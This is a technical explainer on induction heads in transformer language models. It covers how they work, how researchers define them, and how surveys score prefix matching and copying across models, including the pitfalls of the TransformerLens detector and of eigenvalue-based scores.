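# Counting Induction Heads Across Language Models: Scores, Thresholds, Layers and Model Size

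## What an induction head is and what a survey of heads measures

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated text. When the current token has appeared earlier in the input, the head finds the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to output that token again. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using two-layer models.

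Large language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and only some of them behave as induction heads. To find them, several research groups have run a single test on every head of a model, or of dozens of models. The results of such a survey depend a good deal on what the test measures, which in turn depends on how the heads work.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, and then a series of layers updates the vectors, each layer adding its output to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can use an earlier layer's output only because it remains in this sum. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit.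 The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Most layers contain a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes a query from the vector there, and it computes a key at every position up to $i$. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one. Leaving out some scaling details, the head's output is

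$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x).$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which affects only where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which affects only what the head writes once it has attended somewhere. An induction head uses its QK circuit for matching and its OV circuit for copying.

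### The mechanism on a short sequence

Suppose the input is *moss tin oar elk tin* and the model has to predict the sixth token. The only useful clue is that *oar* followed *tin* earlier, since knowledge of English doesn't help.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | moss | tin | oar | elk | tin |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | moss | tin | oar | elk |

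In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity into the current position. The vector at position 3 then encodes both its own token, *oar*, and the token before it, *tin*.

The induction head itself performs the second step, in a later layer. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, *tin*, and its keys come from the marks in the bottom row of the table. Only the mark at position 3 matches, so the head attends mostly to *oar*, not to the earlier *tin*. This is easy to get wrong when reading attention plots. The head's OV circuit then raises the logit of the token it attends to, and the model predicts *oar*.

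Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. They also noticed that when the current token has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the input and adds almost nothing to the prediction. Researchers now call a token used this way an attention sink.

Their evidence came from a two-layer model without MLPs. They measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head and found that the induction heads draw on one head that attends mainly to the previous token. They then fed the model random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. They also examined the weights. Matching and copying both require a matrix that maps tokens back to themselves,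 and such a matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. Every induction head in the model was near the positive extreme on this measure for both circuits. They later found a software bug that had affected their composition diagram. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-step account is incomplete even for this small model.

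### Why one layer is not enough

All heads in a layer run in parallel and read the same residual stream. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains information about *oar* but not *tin*, so no key computed there can match a query for *tin*. The previous-token head must therefore be in an earlier layer than the induction head.

A one-layer model can do something cruder. Elhage and colleagues describe its heads as tables of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a particular next token. If *oar* often follows *tin* in the training data, a head can attend from *tin* back to any earlier *oar* and copy it. It cannot do this for an arbitrary new pair. The tables also produce errors. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

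Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task on inputs of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with constant $h$ and $m$, and $p$ only has to grow with $\log n$.

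The proof uses a communication game. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. Her message must be at least $k$ bits long. To turn the game into an induction task, Alice writes her bits as a sequence with an empty slot before each one. Bob puts a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants, zeros in the other slots, and another question mark at the end. Correct induction from the final question mark returns the bit that follows the earlier one, which is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a weighted average over positions, which separates into a part Alice can compute alone and a part Bob can compute alone. Alice can send her part for all the heads in a message of roughly $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

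This result is about growth and does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of ordinary size. The typical toy model of Elhage and colleagues had 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Even at one bit of precision, $hmp$ is 9,216, well above the context length. Stronger evidence about real models comes from training them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked models of many sizes through training and saw induction heads form in all except those with one layer.

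They also changed the architecture to test the explanation. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned in training, so a first-layer key can draw on two adjacent tokens. One-layer models with this change developed the sharp improvement from added context that ordinary one-layer models lack. So an induction head needs a key that depends on the preceding token, and a standard transformer needs a second layer to provide one.

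Two other versions of the circuit also use two layers. In models that add position information to the residual stream, an earlier head can retrieve the position of the previous match, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Heads can also match on more than one preceding token, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for a prefix of any fixed length.

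### Three definitions

Olsson and colleagues conceded that the 2021 paper had been vague about what counts as an induction head. The paper had used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Later work has separated them, and researchers now identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated text, by the mechanism in their weights, or by their causal effect on the output.

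Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour rather than their weights, because analysing weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. Under their definition, an induction head does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because on ordinary text a head could attend to the right word by guessing which words are plausible. They also noted that real heads fall along a continuum on both properties, although some differ clearly from chance.

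Under the mechanistic definition, an induction head is a head that copies using keys or queries built from an earlier head's output. This definition is harder to check than the behavioural one, but it tells you more about a head that meets it. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a forum post on this distinction, argues that knowing the mechanism lets a researcher predict how a head will act on slightly different data and what removing it will do. A high behavioural score does not justify either prediction.

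In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien complains that people confuse the two definitions, measuring a head's behaviour in a large model and then talking as if they had found the two-step circuit there. The circuit does not fully explain even the small models. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a simple version of the account on a two-layer model by replacing whatever the account treats as irrelevant and checking how much performance survived. Variengien takes the results to show that the heads use many more paths than the account describes, and thinks it far too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens. This objection seems right, and it applies to every survey that relies on such tokens.

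Causal effect is the most direct of the three. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) run a model on two prompts. In one, the second half repeats the first. In the other, they replace the first half with different tokens so that nothing repeats. They take one head's output at the last position of the repeating prompt and insert it at the same place in the run on the other prompt. If this makes the correct next token more probable, the head's output carried information about that token. The head's token-copying score is the average increase in that token's probability, and they computed it for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

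They also measured attention, which lets us compare two of the definitions. In Llama-2-7b the causal score and the attention score correlate at 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other, and some heads rank very differently on the two scores. The same study found heads that copy whole words or names by attending to the last token of a multi-token word and skipping the next token. The causal scores for this kind of copying do not correlate with those for copying single tokens.

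### What a behavioural test misses

Surveys mostly use the behavioural definition anyway because it takes less work to apply. Running a model once on a repeated random sequence gives the attention pattern of every head. The test needs no labelled data and works on any model with public weights. Patching as Feucht and colleagues do, with 1,024 prompts and a model of 1,024 heads, takes about a million patched passes. Reading the mechanism from the weights of a model with dozens of layers is still a research project for each circuit.

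The test on random tokens can err in both directions. Variengien found four heads in GPT-2 Small that rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying. All four belong to a known circuit that picks the right name in sentences about two people. Two of them move the name to the output, while the other two influence the output through later heads, which a score for direct copying does not capture. Random tokens remove the other patterns a head might respond to, and Variengien suspects that some heads perform induction only when those patterns are absent. A commenter on the same post reports the opposite case, in which heads in GPT-2 Small depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

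Switching to natural text does not fully solve this, because the score counts only exact token matches and does not track looser ones. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) scored the heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary documents and found induction heads at every depth. The early heads mostly copied literally. Later ones matched more loosely, across languages or between antonyms, and one matched on rhyme, attending from *gleam* to the line break after *dream*.

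Heads that pass the test can also behave differently. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times in Qwen2.5-1.5B's input, some induction heads attend more to the token that followed its latest occurrence, and others to the token that followed its first. A test on a sequence with only one earlier match cannot distinguish these heads.

### What a survey reports

A survey's raw output is a score for each head. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* presents attention scores for about 40 open models as heatmaps, with one cell per head. Many surveys add a copying score, because a head can attend to the right token without copying it.

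Counting induction heads requires a threshold. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both scores, and seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do.

The same scores also show which layers contain the high-scoring heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that a small group of heads in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, had high prefix-matching scores, and that all of them were in layer 31 or higher. Dividing a head's layer number by the total number of layers gives its relative depth, which can be compared with that of heads in a shallower model.

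The last quantity is the trend with model size. Measuring it requires using the same test and threshold on models of different sizes. Bigger models have more heads, so the number of induction heads can rise even when their share of all heads stays flat or falls.

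## How attention to the earlier match is scored

Researchers separately score the two halves of the behavioural definition, attending and copying. The prefix-matching score measures attending and runs from 0 to 1. Research groups compute it in several ways, so two published scores for the same model may not be comparable.

### The basic procedure

A researcher draws $N$ random tokens, writes them out twice in the same order, and puts the model's start token in front. (The start token is a special token that marks the beginning of a text.) The model reads the sequence once, and the researcher saves the attention weights of every head. Each token in the second copy has one correct target: the token after its first occurrence. The score is the average weight a head puts on these targets. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, used it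 to find induction heads in language models that transcribe speech. Their formula for a head $h$ is

$$PM(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A^{h}_{i,\; i-N+1}.$$

The start token is at position 0, and $A^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The sum leaves out the last token of the sequence, because its target would be in the second copy. The result is averaged over 40 random sequences, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one of them.

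With $N = 50$, the first copy fills positions 1 to 50 and the second fills positions 51 to 100. The token at position 51 first appeared at position 1, so its target is position 2. In general, the target of position $i$ in the second copy is position $i-49$.

A head that ignores content and spreads its attention evenly still gets a small score. At position $i$ it can attend to $i+1$ tokens, counting the start token and the current one, so the target receives $1/(i+1)$. The average over positions 51 to 99 is

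$$\frac{1}{49}\left(\frac{1}{52}+\frac{1}{53}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.014.$$

An ideal induction head scores 1. A head that always puts 0.4 of its attention on the target and the rest on the start token scores 0.4, about 29 times the uniform baseline.

Because the score is an average over positions, a head that puts 40% of its attention on the target at every position scores 0.4, and so does a head that attends fully to the target at 40% of positions and ignores it elsewhere. Telling them apart requires looking at the attention weights themselves. In a plot of every position against every other, the first head produces a faint, unbroken diagonal line, while the second produces a bright line with gaps.

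Olsson and colleagues checked their version of the score against the weights of small attention-only models. For each head, they took the part of its QK circuit that reads from earlier heads, gave most weight to the earlier heads that attend to the previous token, and summed the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A large positive sum suggests the two-step mechanism, and it correlated well with the prefix-matching score. This supports the score in small models, but the check covers only one route through the weights, and large models have many others.

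### The versions in use

In the original test, Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start token. They excluded the most and least common tokens and averaged over 10 sequences.

Their text is inconsistent about which token counts as the target. In the definition, the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is the one after the earlier occurrence. In the description of the measurement, the target is the token *before* the earlier occurrence. A September 2022 correction seems to have made this worse by replacing correct wording. Later researchers have used the token after the earlier occurrence, which is the only reading that fits the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B].

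With four copies, a token in the fourth has three earlier matches, and a researcher can either add up the attention on all three or average over them. The three later copies contain 75 tokens and 150 pairs of a token with an earlier match. A head that puts all its attention on matches scores 1 if the researcher adds up the weights for each token, but 0.5 if the researcher averages over all 150 pairs. The description by Olsson and colleagues, read literally, is the average over pairs.

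Crosbie and Shutova (2024) describe their score in much the same terms in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They repeated 50 tokens four times, excluded the 4% most common and least common tokens, and averaged over five sequences. Their top head in Llama-3-8B scored 0.98. An average over pairs could not be that high, so they must have added up the weights for each token. Applying their 0.3 cut-off to scores averaged over pairs would be equivalent to using a cut-off of 0.6 on their scale.

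Heads also differ in which match they attend to when there are several. If a researcher uses four copies but measures only attention to the most recent match, a head that always attends to the first match scores 1/3, because it scores 1 in the second copy and 0 in the third and fourth. Using only two copies avoids this problem.

Most recent versions of the test use two copies. The test in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses 30 sequences, each with a start token and 50 tokens from the middle of the vocabulary, given twice. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) computes a similar score by defining the attention pattern of an ideal induction head and measuring how closely each real head matches it. A head that always matches scores 1.

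TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's open-source library for studying the internals of GPT-style models, makes a two-copy version easy to run. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* generates 10 sequences of 50 random tokens, repeats each one once, and averages each head's attention to the token 49 places back. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* used the same basic measure.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer input, with 1,000 common tokens given twice. The table compares the inputs and shows the score that a head with evenly spread attention would get under each version. The scores for the four-copy versions assume that the weights are summed for each token.

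| Version | Input | Choice of tokens | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | start token, 25 tokens × 4 | most and least common excluded | 0.031 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 tokens × 4 | top and bottom 4% excluded | 0.016 |
| TransformerLens notebook | 50 tokens × 2 | token numbers 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.014 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | start token, 50 tokens × 2 | middle of the vocabulary | 0.014 |
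| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | start token, 50 tokens × 2 | whole vocabulary | 0.014 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens × 2 | commonly used tokens | 0.0007 |

The baselines are all small compared with the scores of real induction heads, so they hardly affect which heads rank highest. They matter more when a study reports an average over all heads or counts heads that are "above chance".

The scores that Bajaj and colleagues report seem to be on a different scale from the others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, their mean over all heads is 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so most heads would score above 0.3. Crosbie and Shutova found only about 3% of heads at 0.3 or more in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model of the same size. Bajaj and colleagues print the usual formula, and longer copies should, if anything, make high scores rarer, so neither seems to explain the difference.

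### The TransformerLens detector

The library also includes a general detector for types of attention head, described on the documentation page *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. The user supplies a text and the name of a head type, and the detector builds a target pattern, a grid with a 1 wherever such a head should attend and a 0 elsewhere. For induction heads, it marks every earlier occurrence of each token and then shifts the marks one place to the right. It then compares the grid with each head's attention, using one of two error measures.

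The default measure, "mul", is the share of a head's total attention that falls on the marked cells. The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the grid and the real attention, divides by the number of tokens, and subtracts the result from 1, giving a score from −1 to 1. The documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, because "abs" can test a more detailed prediction, such as 0.2 of the attention on one token and 0.8 on another. Both measures can exclude attention to the start token.

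Both measures differ from the prefix-matching score. They use every row of the attention grid, including those for the first copy, where induction is impossible because no token has an earlier match. The next table compares four imaginary heads on the same input as before, a start token followed by 50 tokens given twice. During the first copy, every head except the one with even attention attends only to the start token.

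| Head's attention in the second copy | Prefix-matching score | "mul" | "mul", start token excluded | "abs" | "abs", start token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the target | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 on the target, 0.6 on the start token | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| All on the start token | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.43 |

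Under the default settings, a perfect induction head scores about 0.5, so applying a cut-off from the literature will count too few heads. Leaving out the start token under "mul" can instead make scores too high, because the detector divides by whatever attention remains. The head with 0.4 on the target gets a perfect score, and so would a head with 0.01 on the target and 0.99 on the start token. Under "abs", leaving out the start token gives 0.5 to a head that does nothing.

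That last number may explain the results of Bajaj and colleagues, who cite TransformerLens for their procedure. Their model averages lie between 0.26 and 0.54, about what one would expect if they used "abs" with the first token excluded and many heads attended mostly to that token. This is a guess, and the formula in their paper contradicts it. Even if the guess is right, their ranking of heads could still be sound, because heads that attend to the target score higher than heads that attend only to the first token.

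*Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) shows that when a user passes a list of texts along with a named head type, the detector processes each text with the default settings and ignores the chosen error measure and exclusions without warning. Under "mul", excluding the start token also overwrites the stored attention weights, so a second measurement on the same saved run starts from altered data. The detector accepts only text, so a researcher must first convert a random token sequence to text, which the tokenizer may then split into different tokens.

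For a survey, the simple average over targets is the better choice because its scale has an obvious meaning and a reader can check it against the formula.

### What changes the score when the head stays the same

Because a head's attention weights add up to one, any attention it doesn't give to a match goes to other tokens, usually the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In several models, an early layer detects the first token and gives it an unusually large internal vector, and heads in later layers then attend to it. A comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues describes an experiment in which Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of an induction head in a two-layer model with an idealised version that attends only to exact matches and the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance that removing the head would lose. Adding matches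 on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

The start token acts as an attention sink and competes with the target for a head's attention, so a low prefix-matching score can come from strong attention to the sink as well as from poor matching. A head that puts 0.4 of its attention on the target and the rest on the start token may write much the same thing to the output as an ideal induction head, only more weakly. Reporting attention to the start token alongside the score helps the reader tell these cases apart.

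If the input has no start token, the first random token becomes the attention sink. Many models were trained with a start token at the beginning of every text, and the TransformerLens notebook warns that Nanda's small models will probably break without one. Olsson and colleagues report in a footnote that some heads that do prefix matching on real data got anomalously low scores on test sequences without a start token.

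The notebook's own induction score omits the start token, which has a second, smaller effect. The score averages a diagonal of 51 entries, although the second copy has only 50 tokens. The extra entry is the attention from the last token of the first copy to the first token of the input. A head that attends only to the first token therefore scores 1/51, or about 0.02, instead of 0. This difference matters little for a head that scores 0.9, but it is larger than the uniform baseline.

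**Sequence length.** For two copies of length $N$, the uniform baseline is roughly $0.69/N$, so it halves when $N$ doubles. Longer copies also put the target further away and add other tokens that can draw attention from it, and both effects lower the score.

Heads that match on several tokens show the opposite pattern. At the start of the second copy, only one token matches, then two in a row, then three, so a head that responds only to three matching tokens misses the first two positions. Its maximum score is 47/49, or 0.96, with 50-token copies and 7/9, or 0.78, with 10-token copies.

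Models record the order of tokens in different ways. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so it cannot run the 2,000-token test of Bajaj and colleagues. Llama and many other newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between them. The same head can therefore match well at 49 tokens and less well at 999. If a survey compares model families using a single copy length, its scores partly reflect how each family handles that distance.

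Some models let certain layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In a layer with a 512-token window, every head must score 0 on two copies of 1,000 tokens, because the target is 999 places back. The same head could score 1 on two copies of 50 tokens. On a long input, the start token also falls outside the window, so the head can't use it as an attention sink and attends to other tokens instead. A short test doesn't capture this change. A survey of such a model needs to use copies shorter than the narrowest window or report the layers with limited attention separately.

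Sampling tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary picks up fragments, control characters and tokens from many scripts, some of which rarely appeared in training. According to a tutorial for Penzai, a software library for inspecting neural networks, Google's Gemma model tends to handle token numbers drawn this way poorly. Excluding rare tokens reduces the problem. Excluding very common ones also makes sense, since a model makes strong predictions about what follows a comma or *the*.

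Scores can also depend on the kind of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model whose vocabulary includes both text and speech tokens, on random sequences of text, of speech and of the two interleaved. Much the same heads scored highest each time, but their scores varied with the input. This supports using the test to rank heads, but suggests that a fixed cut-off may not be equivalent across kinds of token.

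Random sampling can also repeat a token within one copy, which gives the head two earlier matches to attend to. With 50 draws from the 9,000 token numbers in the TransformerLens notebook, this happens in about one sequence in eight. It affects only a couple of positions, so it barely changes the average score. With a pool of a hundred tokens, repeats would be a serious problem unless the researcher sampled without replacement.

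### False positives from fixed distances and repeated tokens

In the standard test with 50-token copies, the target is always 49 places back. A head that attends 49 places back regardless of the text would get a perfect score without matching any tokens.

Training is unlikely to produce a head that always attends exactly 49 tokens back, so the risk of mistaking such a head for an induction head is probably small when the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long. Heads that attend broadly to recent text are more common, but a head that spreads its attention evenly over the last 50 tokens scores only 0.02. The risk is greater with shorter sequences. If a researcher repeats a five-token phrase, the target is four tokens back, and a head that tends to attend a few tokens back can look like an induction head.

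Duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, cause a different mistake. In the worked example, such a head attends from position 51 to position 1, while an induction head attends to position 2. A duplicate-token head that attends only to the earlier occurrence scores 0 on prefix matching, but because the two positions are adjacent, an off-by-one error in the code would swap the two patterns. A head can also attend to the whole neighbourhood of the earlier occurrence, and it then gets a moderate score even if it has no special preference for the token that comes next. Bajaj and colleagues note this tendency in earlier work on heads with high induction scores.

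Measuring attention at several distances on the same input reveals both the coding error and the blurred heads. A duplicate-token head's attention peaks 50 places back, and an induction head's peaks at 49. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in a sentence, also compared two distances. It measured each head's attention to the previous token and to the token after the earlier match, 99 places back. Both scores used the same repeated random tokens, so the differences come from the heads. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (layer first, then head) had the highest previous-token scores, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores.

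Ruling out attention at a fixed distance requires changing the input, most simply to a random sequence of the same length with no repetition. A head that always attends 49 places back keeps its score on this input, while an induction head attends to the start token instead and scores nearly 0. A researcher can also vary the length of the copies, or insert a random number of other tokens between them, so that the distance to the target changes from one sequence to the next.

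Shuffling the second copy separates all three types at once. Suppose *tin* is at position 12 in the first copy and at position 80 after the shuffle. From position 80, a duplicate-token head attends to position 12, an induction head to position 13, and a head with a fixed distance of 49 to position 31. But shuffling also destroys nearly all matches longer than one token, so an induction head that needs two or three matching tokens will fail this test. The test works best as a follow-up for heads that already score high on the ordinary input.

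### Scoring heads on natural text

Models don't normally process random tokens, so one compromise is to repeat a natural passage. Tom Lieberum, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models a long extract from Harry Potter in which the first paragraph appeared twice. In head 20 of layer 21 of GPT2-XL, and head 0 of layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. The model behaves more normally on a passage that makes sense, but a head could also find the right token through grammar or meaning.

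On text without deliberate repetition, the score depends heavily on which text is used. The TransformerLens detector, for instance, divides by all of a head's attention, whether or not the current token has appeared before. If only 30% of the tokens in a document have an earlier match, a perfect induction head scores at most 0.3. Code and legal documents are more repetitive than fiction, so the same head would score higher on them. Averaging only over tokens that have an earlier match fixes this, though the number of matches per token still varies.

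*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head in GPT-2 departs from its average behaviour. On natural text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on this measure because the repetition they respond to is rare, so they can be easy to miss. On repeated text, four of them (5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) had the largest increases of any heads in the model, between 0.48 and 0.64, while heads that carry information about absolute position became more predictable. Comparing the two kinds of text is therefore another way to tell induction heads from positional ones, and the only special input it needs is the repeated sequence.

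The most careful treatment of distance on natural text comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026). It measured attention in Mistral-7B over 100 stretches of text, each 2,048 tokens long. After excluding attention sinks, this left 192 million pairs of a token and an earlier token. For each pair, the study divided the head's attention by that head's average attention at a similar distance:

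$$\text{lift}_{i,j} = \frac{A_{i,j}}{\text{mean attention of the same head at the distance } i-j}.$$

A lift of 1 means that the head attends to this token as much as it usually attends to tokens that far back. A head that attends at a fixed distance gets a lift of about 1 everywhere, however strong its attention, so it can't be mistaken for an induction head.

Lift rose roughly exponentially with the number of consecutive matching tokens. The pattern held when the study used only tokens at least 65 places back, so nearby text doesn't explain it. In a 7-billion-parameter model run on ordinary prose, heads evidently give much more weight to long matches than to single-token ones. The repeated random sequence is therefore an easy test, since by the end of a 50-token copy the match is dozens of tokens long.

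Lift is a ratio, so it can't replace the prefix-matching score. A head whose average attention at some distance is 0.0001 reaches a lift of 100 by putting 1% of its attention on the match, which is too little to move much information.

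## How copying is scored

A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not how it affects the prediction, because the head's QK and OV circuits are separate. Suppose three heads attend from the second *tin* to *oar* in the sequence *moss tin oar elk tin*. The first raises the logit of *oar*, making the model more likely to continue the repetition. The second lowers that logit. The third leaves it unchanged and writes something that only later layers use. All three get a perfect prefix-matching score, but only the first is an induction head.

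*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) treats the attention pattern and the rise in the attended token's probability as separate steps of the circuit, and calls the second step inductive copying. Researchers measure inductive copying either from a head's weights or from its output on a test input.

### A score from the weights

Elhage and colleagues follow a token through the head's OV circuit to the logits. The path is a product of matrices:

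$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.$$

$W_E$ turns a token into a vector, $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. $M$ has one column for each input token and one row for each output token. The column for *oar* lists what the head adds to every logit when all its attention is on *oar*. The diagonal entry in that column is what the head adds to the logit for *oar* itself, so a copying head should have mostly positive numbers on the diagonal.

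With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, and a survey needs a single number. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that multiple. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. If it is negative, attending lowers them. The copying score is

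$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}.$$

For a head with eigenvalues 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 4 and the sum of absolute values is 6, so the score is 0.67. A head with only positive eigenvalues scores 1, and one with only negative eigenvalues scores −1. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones and scores close to 0. Some eigenvalues are complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

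The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries. The numerator is therefore the sum of every vocabulary token's effect on its own logit, with rare and common tokens counting equally.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a slightly different statistic, the number of positive real eigenvalues. In the example, two of the three are positive, a share of 0.67, which matches the score. If the last eigenvalue were −4, the share would still be 0.67, but the score would fall to 1/9 (0.11). The two statistics can therefore rank heads differently.

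The score can be computed efficiently. A typical head works in 64 dimensions, so at most 64 eigenvalues of $M$ are non-zero. Because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues can replace the 50,000 × 50,000 matrix with a 64 × 64 one. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of hallucination in models that answer from retrieved documents, says the eigenvalue method takes too much compute for large models and estimates the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the sum of the diagonal. The smaller matrix makes this estimate unnecessary, and the estimate can be misleading. For example, eigenvalues of 5, −1 and −1 have a positive sum although most of them are negative.

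When Elhage and colleagues scored the heads of a one-layer model for copying, 10 of the 12 were clearly copying. A one-layer model has no induction heads, so copying alone can't identify an induction head.

### Where the eigenvalues mislead

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

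Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 3. The head promotes the second token whichever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues warn that this can happen because the eigenvectors of $M$ need not be at right angles to each other. They treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, that a head copies on average.

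A head can also copy less precisely than the definition of an induction head requires. An eigenvector may contrast whole groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words, so that each word raises the logits of its group. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. The OV circuit of such a head may score well even if it doesn't single out the exact word the head attended to.

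A more serious problem in large models is that $W_E$ is the wrong input. A head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of 19 or 20 earlier layers, and the formula omits them all. The first MLP layer alone can change a token's vector considerably. One partial remedy, used by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues in *Copy Suppression* (2023), is to pass each token through that layer and replace $W_E$ with the resulting vectors, which they call the model's effective embeddings. This still omits what later layers add.

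The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a head and again before the model computes the logits. The amount of rescaling depends on the vector, so some columns of $M$ should be larger relative to others than the formula makes them. This can change the eigenvalues, whereas rescaling every token by the same amount would cancel out of the ratio.

Negative scores also need care, because a head with a negative score may have little to do with stopping the model from repeating a word. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used the eigenvalue score on small models trained to continue numerical sequences and found second-layer heads that attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and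 suggested that these heads clear old information out of the residual stream.

### A score from the output

Olsson and colleagues wanted a measure that works on large models with MLPs, so they looked at each head's output when the model runs. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on them.
2. Take the head's output and multiply it by $W_U$. This gives the head's direct contribution to each logit, ignoring whatever later layers do with the output.
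3. Subtract the mean from these contributions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences matter.
4. Replace negative values with zero, which leaves only the logits that the head raises.
5. Divide the rise for the attended token by the rise for all tokens in the sample, rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 samples.

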